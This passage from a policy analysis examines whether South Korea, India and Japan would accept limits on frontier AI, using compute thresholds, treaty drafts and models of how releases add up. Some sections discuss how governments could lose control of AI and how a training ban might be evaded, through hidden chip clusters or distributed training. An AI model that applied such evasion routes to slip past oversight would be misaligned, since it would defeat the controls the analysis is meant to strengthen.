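$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 7\times10^{14}} \approx 1.4\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 17 days, and California's in five and a half months. The first Korean company to face the Act's compute-based duties may therefore be one that the state partly owns.

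The Act also doesn't list biological weapons or loss of control among the risks to assess. It refers instead to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. It has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The financial regulator asks financial companies to report AI incidents that could threaten the wider system, but its guidelines are voluntary and cover only that sector. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for developers above the compute threshold, which could fill part of this gap.

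AI developed and used solely for defence or national security is exempt. Naver's small military model may qualify. The frontier model probably won't, even though the government wants it for cybersecurity, because it is also meant for many other uses.

European law could in principle reach further. LG added French, Italian, Portuguese and Polish to K-EXAONE 2.0, which suggests it hoped for European customers. But the EU's testing duty applies only to models with systemic risk, and K-EXAONE appears to be well below the threshold at which the EU presumes such risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of open-weight models to put safeguards in place before release and warn downstream users about risks.

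### Guidance in Japan and India

Japan has an AI Promotion Act, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law that covers general-purpose AI. They did find a good deal of non-binding guidance, which companies may still feel bound to follow. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as meaning "obey", because firms that ignore it may lose government business.

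Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI is the clearest example of safety duties that bind builders. Suppliers have to complete check sheets on testing and conformity and report serious incidents. The government verifies the system before use and again after a major update. These requirements will apply to the five companies in the Digital Agency's trial if the agency decides to buy their models. They don't bind a company that only publishes weights and sells nothing to the government.

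Noetra is different because NEDO plans to own the rights to its models. The state could require particular tests under its contract, which would be a stronger control than any the study found in Japanese guidance.

India's only binding rules in the sample apply to online intermediaries, not to companies that build models. Intermediaries must report some illegal material to the authorities or lose their legal protection for what users post. India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines are not binding, but they address loss of control more specifically than South Korea's Act does. They advise developers to keep a human in charge of critical actions by autonomous systems, and they are one of only two documents in the study that call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system.

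The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, with no threat of penalties for what is reported. India is the only country in the study that treats the lack of penalties as a deliberate choice. There is a good case for this, since companies are likely to report problems more honestly if the reports can't be used against them. But the approach works less well if nothing else requires companies to report, and none of India's five reporting provisions applies to the company that built the model.

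India may be able to strengthen safety duties without a new law. Sarvam's chips and BharatGen's grant came through the IndiaAI Mission, which releases support as builders reach milestones, and a safety test could be one of those milestones. But safety received only 0.2% of the mission's original budget.

### What the safety institutes can do

South Korea, Japan and India each have an AI safety institute that can develop tests, run them and advise the government. None of the three has enforcement powers, so they cannot order a company to fix a model or delay its release because of what they find. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has given its body, the European AI Office, the power to act on the results.

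Open weights let these institutes examine a model without the developer's cooperation, which they usually need for a closed model. An institute can download Motif 3 or Sarvam 105B, retrain a copy to stop refusing requests, and test what it can do. It could also share the results with institutes abroad. But by then everyone else can download the model too, so the test has to happen before publication to be of much use. For that, the institute again needs the developer's agreement or a government order.

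### Diplomacy

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding international treaty on AI. India and South Korea did not take part in negotiating it, nor did any other country in South Asia or continental East Asia. Joining later would not restrict their builders much, because the convention deals with AI systems in general and, according to Schwab and colleagues, mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction.

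Summit declarations have been weaker still. The February 2025 Paris declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI for the public and did not treat the most advanced models differently, so a government could cite it in support of publishing weights. Governments have also set up an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The network may help them agree on how to test a model, but it doesn't give institutes the power to compel developers if they lack that power at home.

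South Korea's main diplomatic idea is to form "an AI coalition centered on K-AI", with South Korea supplying everything from the underlying technology to the services. Herald Business attributes the plan to Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, who said that on trips abroad he had found many countries wanting AI cooperation that did not depend on the United States or China. This is mainly an export plan. The report of his remarks doesn't mention common safety rules, though countries using the same Korean models would have a reason to want them tested. Bae was more careful about working with China, and said that any decision would have to consider relations with Washington.

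Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains and does not govern what developers may release. South Korea, India and Japan were not among the September signatories of Finland's call for control of frontier models. The same month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI. That agreement does not limit any company's models, and the dialogue is bilateral, so South Korea, India and Japan are not part of it.

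*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers one explanation for this sort of caution. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have technical ability and ties to both superpowers. Because nobody knows which country's technology or rules will win, a state that commits early may end up tied to the losing side. Swing states therefore benefit from putting off decisions and cooperating with each superpower only on selected issues.

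Tran also thinks these states could become brokers between the United States and China. Even developers only partly understand how large models work, and the two countries cannot credibly check each other's abilities or promises. Trust then has to come from audits and certificates, which a capable third country could provide. Tran compares this to how regulators approved drugs based on trials and monitoring without fully knowing how the drugs worked.

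The first half of this theory fits the record better than the second. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug, but the Korean and Indian institutes have no power to refuse anything. South Korea would also have a conflict of interest if it certified American and Chinese models while trying to sell its own. Singapore looks like a more natural broker because its national program adapts other countries' models and doesn't compete at the frontier.

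### Would they accept limits?

The AI Basic Act is the best evidence that a government can both support national builders and regulate them. But if the threshold is close to the EU's or California's, the Act has so far placed little burden on Korean builders. Enforcement will be harder if the frontier developer crosses the threshold, because the government would then have to apply the law to a company in which it holds shares and whose model it has called a national strategic asset.

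Builders in Japan and India may have binding safety duties despite the lack of binding law, because both governments can attach conditions to money, chips and contracts. Schwab and colleagues did not examine funding agreements, some of which may be stricter than the published guidance. But nothing public suggests that any of the three governments has required a builder to test for biological or cyber risks before releasing its weights.

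The diplomatic record is even harder to interpret. A government may decline to sign a general appeal because it dislikes the wording or doesn't want to annoy Washington. It might still accept a specific deal that offered something valuable in return, such as secure access to chips or the best American models. As far as the public record shows, nobody has offered Seoul, New Delhi or Tokyo such a deal, so none of them has had the chance to accept or refuse one.

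The rules a government sets for its own builders are probably a better guide to its willingness to accept limits than the agreements it signs. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps at home before the world agrees on which capabilities to ban. South Korea has an obvious opportunity to do so in the call for applications to its frontier program. If the ministry requires tests for dangerous capabilities and reserves the right to stop a release, that would be real evidence that it accepts limits. If it asks only for performance, other governments should assume that safety conditions will have to come from elsewhere.

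## Whether more builders make agreement on limits harder

South Korea, India and Japan could all attach safety conditions to their support for model builders. Whether a US–China agreement on limits would need them to depends partly on what people mean when they say that AI has too many players to control. They may be counting any of four groups:

- Builders can train a model past whatever line an agreement draws.
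- Veto players are the parties whose consent the agreement needs.
- Spoilers can defeat the agreement on their own by releasing a model.
- Users can misuse a model once someone has released it.

The Netherlands has no builder near the frontier, but ASML's machines give it influence over the supply of chips. Leicht warns that middle powers with a weak position in AI might use such influence to slow the technology down. The Netherlands is therefore a possible veto player but not a spoiler. Motif, a small startup, has no seat in any negotiation but could act as a spoiler by publishing a model overnight.

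The number of builders has very little effect on the number of users. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model was released, anyone who can rent a server could therefore run it, and the release of a second, similar model would add hardly any users.

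### Weakest links

Most public goods add up. If one town on a river pollutes less, the water gets cleaner by that much. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any member of the group provides, as with the strength of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest:

$$X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n) \qquad X_{\text{best shot}} = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

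Keeping dangerous weights private looks like a weakest-link good, because if seven builders withhold their models and an eighth releases its weights, anyone can get the eighth builder's model.

People contribute too little to most public goods, but Hirshleifer shows that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on others to make up for their own failure. If every other builder is holding back, the last one knows that its release would undo their restraint. But this only helps if that builder wants the restraint to succeed. One that doubts the danger, or expects to profit from a release, has little reason to hold back.

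A willing country may also be unable to do its part. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) examines a disease that had to be eliminated everywhere, including in countries that couldn't do it without help. The worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs, yet raising the money was difficult and the campaign very nearly failed. An AI agreement might likewise need funding for testing and inspections in countries that lack the means. Unlike the smallpox campaign, it would also have to limit something that companies sell.

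The best-shot rule helps identify which builder could most weaken an agreement, because an attacker will want the most capable model anyone has published. If Chinese developers stopped publishing under an agreement, their old weights would still circulate, and a Korean builder would become a spoiler only once it released a more capable model. An agreement between the two leading countries can therefore create new spoilers, though only after a delay.

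### The unilateralist's curse

A builder could also release a dangerous model while meaning well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) ask what happens when several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement of the common good. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them.

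In their model the step has a true value, and each agent's estimate equals that value plus a random error. If the step is harmful, each agent has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With *N* agents whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

The agents in the model are unselfish and unbiased, and their average judgement is sound. But the most optimistic agent decides, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic. Suppose the agents' errors follow a bell curve and the step's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. A single agent would then mistake the step for a beneficial one about 16% of the time, but with four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

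National rules don't remove the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every builder defers to its own government, the unilateralist's curse reappears between governments, and the step is most likely to go ahead in the country that is most optimistic about it.

They suggest that the agents pool their evidence or take a majority vote. Agents that can't communicate could each set a higher threshold for acting, which should rise with the number of agents. Under one set of assumptions, a lone agent should act on any estimated value above zero, while each of two agents should wait for an estimate of 0.54 and each of four for 1. For model builders, this would mean sharing test results and treating competitors' restraint as a reason for caution.

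An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the original paper's concession that acting alone seems to have worked out well quite often in the past. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The reply is a fair warning against treating every open release as a mistake, especially since released models have many good uses. It is less persuasive about a release that exceeds a limit governments set after looking at the evidence, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

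The same logic applies to treaties. Where every signatory has to ratify, the most pessimistic government can block an agreement that would benefit everyone. If each government is 90% likely to ratify, independently of the others, an agreement that needs two ratifications has an 81% chance of taking effect, and one that needs eight has a 43% chance. Negotiators therefore risk a veto from each government they include, but a government they leave out may let its builders undermine the agreement.

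### Two builders or eight

Suppose that each builder has a 5% chance per year of releasing a model past an agreed line. The figure is invented, but it shows how the risk grows with the number of builders:

$$1-0.95^2 \approx 10\% \qquad 1-0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

Over five years the chance of at least one release would be 40% with two builders and 87% with eight.

These results assume that the builders act independently, which they don't. Nearly all train on Nvidia's chips, many use Nvidia's data or DeepSeek's methods, and they follow the same leading developers. Whatever enables one builder to exceed a limit will probably help the others exceed it too.

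To see how much this matters, suppose that in one year out of five a leading developer publishes a method that makes the line much easier to cross. In those years each builder has a 21% chance of a release past the line, and in other years 1%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release among eight builders is now

$$0.2\,(1-0.79^8) + 0.8\,(1-0.99^8) \approx 23\%$$

With two builders it is 9%, almost the same as before. If all eight builders always acted together, it would be 5%, the same as for a single builder.

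The expected number of releases by eight builders is 0.4 a year in every version, so shared causes only bunch the releases together. But an agreement could target those causes. If the leaders kept their new methods private, every year would be quiet, and the risk with eight builders would be under 8%, which is less than the risk from two independent builders in the first version.

When one builder stops publishing, the others can also have more reason to continue, because there are more users left for them. Builders also differ in how likely they are to cross the line. A Japanese company whose model is far below it has practically no chance of crossing it this year, while a team just short of it might cross with its next model.

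### A treaty with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty that keeps the number of vetoes low. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is therefore much stricter than a limit meant only to stop AI from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

An Executive Council runs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It decides by consensus, and either country can also veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. The council can admit other members or let other countries join its debates without voting. Scher and colleagues want few vetoes so that the council can change the rules quickly.

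Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and move them there. Monitoring of training would begin at 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. Training would be banned at 10²⁴ operations, which would take them about two years. A single hidden cluster below the 16-chip limit would therefore be of little use to someone trying to evade the ban.

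Sarvam 105B is an example of what the draft treaty would require of a country without a veto. Its estimated training compute falls between the two thresholds, so India would have to report the training run in advance and give the technical body access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, so either could block it. The developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would ban the run if it used about a third more compute.

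India seems very unlikely to let a Chinese inspector stop an Indian training run unless it gets a lot in return. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions or, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the risks, and think a determined US–China coalition could bring in or suppress the rest.

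Scher and colleagues' comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Since Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster, that success rate would not be good enough. Although the draft formally has two veto players, in practice it needs the cooperation of every government with a capable builder, or the means to stop that builder by force.

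### How governments could lose control

Barnett starts from the same treaty and lists four groups of developments, 15 in all, that could make it unworkable. Governments could lose track of chips. Compute thresholds could stop being useful. Someone could create a catastrophically dangerous model, and Barnett includes models whose only danger is that they could help build something worse. Politics could also obstruct the treaty.

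He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including the development and the release of such a model. Even if the developer had never released the model, deleting it would not be enough, because the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

The spread of builders is only part of one item, on geopolitical change. He argues that the United States and China could now make an agreement and each bring in its allies. If more countries develop advanced AI, there will be "more individual actors to appease", and fewer countries may be willing to follow either power. He rates such changes as difficult to reverse, a step below almost impossible.

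Barnett worries a lot about chips that nobody can find, including stockpiles that governments build up before a ban or keep at military sites. Most of the chips in the national programs are easier to trace. South Korea's planned GPUs and Noetra's will be in large installations with public budgets. India relies on cloud companies, which is close to Barnett's recommendation of giving buyers remote access to a few big data centres instead of selling chips to many small buyers.

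The programs' publications are more of a problem. Barnett thinks an agreement would have to restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research lets developers train equally capable models with less computing power. South Korea requires the teams in its competition to publish their technology. A technical report that explains how to train more efficiently could weaken a limit on computing power even if the model it describes is harmless.

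### When catching up is enough

A country outside an agreement might endanger it without releasing any models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap training compute. South Korea, India and Japan are not NATO members, so they would start outside it.

Most treaties let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke's typical case is an outsider, once far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centres have taken about that long to build and members would want time to stay ahead. Japan has allowed 14 months between the start of construction on Noetra's system and its first use, so members would probably know about a similar project before it was in use.

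Finke assumes that members would raise the cap in steps, and the starting level matters a great deal. If the cap started at 10²⁴ operations, members would have grounds to leave on the first day, because LG has already trained a model past that level. No Korean, Indian or Japanese builder is close to 10²⁶, though South Korea's frontier program may reach it. A lower cap gives more protection while it lasts, but more outsiders can train models that reach it.

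His preferred design starts with a fixed period. A new organisation would be set up at the start and, when the period ends, would state what has to happen before members relax the limits. South Korea might find this easier to accept than an open-ended halt that left it permanently in third place. The drawback, he says, is that developers could use the fixed period to prepare to speed up afterwards.

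### Does every capable builder add a party?

Under the argument about control, each capable builder is a reason to bring another government into an agreement. The best support for this is that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing every year. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴, about as much as Motif 3's pre-training, in a little over four years at the slow rate and in about 13 months at the fast rate. So even if today's national models are harmless, builders of the same size could exceed almost any fixed limit on ability within a few years.

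One government can answer for several builders in an agreement on limits, so the many builders in South Korea and India would add only two parties. This assumes that each government can control its builders, including ones it no longer supports, such as Motif.

The more serious objection is to the fourth premise. The United States might be able to hold most of these builders back by withholding chips, whatever their governments wanted.

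### Would two states be enough?

Dangerous abilities should appear first in the most expensive models, which very few companies can afford. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. Each product that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI.

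Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that concentrating chips in fewer places reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They suggest that if export controls and excellent security preserved the American lead, the United States might be able to control frontier development for a while through its own laws, without an agreement.

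This argument is strong for a high limit but weaker for a low one, because capabilities that first appear at the frontier later spread to other developers. Belfield wrote that no startup could raise the money for a frontier training run. That is still true of the best models, but the startup Motif followed perhaps eight months behind them. If the leaders stopped, followers would have fewer new models and methods to learn from, so they might slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

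Controlling chips also involves governments whether or not they build models. Taiwan makes most AI chips, the Netherlands has ASML and South Korea makes much of the memory. The United States has a lot of influence over all three, but a strategy that depends on their cooperation involves more than two parties. Scher and colleagues see a need for a special arrangement with Taiwan, like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

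Chips that builders already own are harder to control. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together through distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if this worked well or if training became much more efficient. An American chip cut-off would therefore give Washington and Beijing some time, probably years for the largest models, before they needed other countries' consent.

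### Builders with an address

State support could also make builders easier to control. Someone who publishes a dangerous model anonymously has no regulator, and a startup that rents chips abroad can move. Sarvam and LG have offices and public commitments, and their governments helped provide their chips. Treaties bind governments, so an agreement can constrain these companies in a way it can't constrain an online group.

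A government that pays for a model also wants it to succeed, so a threat that would make a startup give in might make a president more determined. A state can also hide a project better than a startup can. The dangers Barnett lists include governments that refuse inspections of military data centres or secret research.

Even so, state backing probably makes agreement easier on balance. It turns some potential spoilers into veto players, whom negotiators can offer something in return for restraint. South Korea might accept release limits in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips, but negotiators can't make that deal with an anonymous uploader. The benefit depends on governments attaching conditions before release, and it shrinks as builders find private money, as Sarvam has.

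### Where the line is drawn

The number of governments that must join an agreement depends heavily on the amount of computing at which its limits start. The table covers builders in South Korea, India, Japan and Canada, and the smaller programs that adapt foreign models.

| Line (operations) | Who has passed it | Who could pass it next |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, California's threshold | Nobody | South Korea's frontier program |
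| 10²⁵, the EU's threshold | Nobody, as far as published figures show | South Korea's frontier program, within weeks of starting |
| 10²⁴, the ban in the MIRI draft | LG, probably SK Telecom and Cohere, perhaps Upstage | Motif and Sarvam, which are just below it |
| 10²³, the draft's ban on further training of existing models | Latam-GPT | Any well-funded adapter |
| 10²², where the draft's monitoring begins | Nearly every program, including the first SEA-LION | – |

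The limit of 10²³ operations exists because people would still have models from before the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025 that had used more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them with open weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, but want to prevent large improvements to them. Latam-GPT's team estimates that its adaptation of Llama exceeded this limit, so the draft agreement would have banned a $550,000 project to teach a model about Latin America. An agreement with that limit would need Chile's cooperation as well as South Korea's, and would look absurd to many of the people it affected.

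If the limit were 10²⁶, the United States and China could begin alone and use chip supplies to keep others below it, as long as the main chip-making countries cooperated. If it were 10²⁴, they would need South Korea to join immediately, and India and Canada very soon.

Governments could also define the line by what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a pathogen. That is closer to what they want to prevent, but nobody can say how many builders are past such a line, because the national builders have published no tests for such abilities. As training becomes more efficient, builders will also need less computing power to reach it.

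An agreement that began with two countries would therefore have to bring in others over time. South Korea would be the obvious first choice, and its conditions for joining would probably be easier to meet before work on its frontier model starts than after investors have paid for it.
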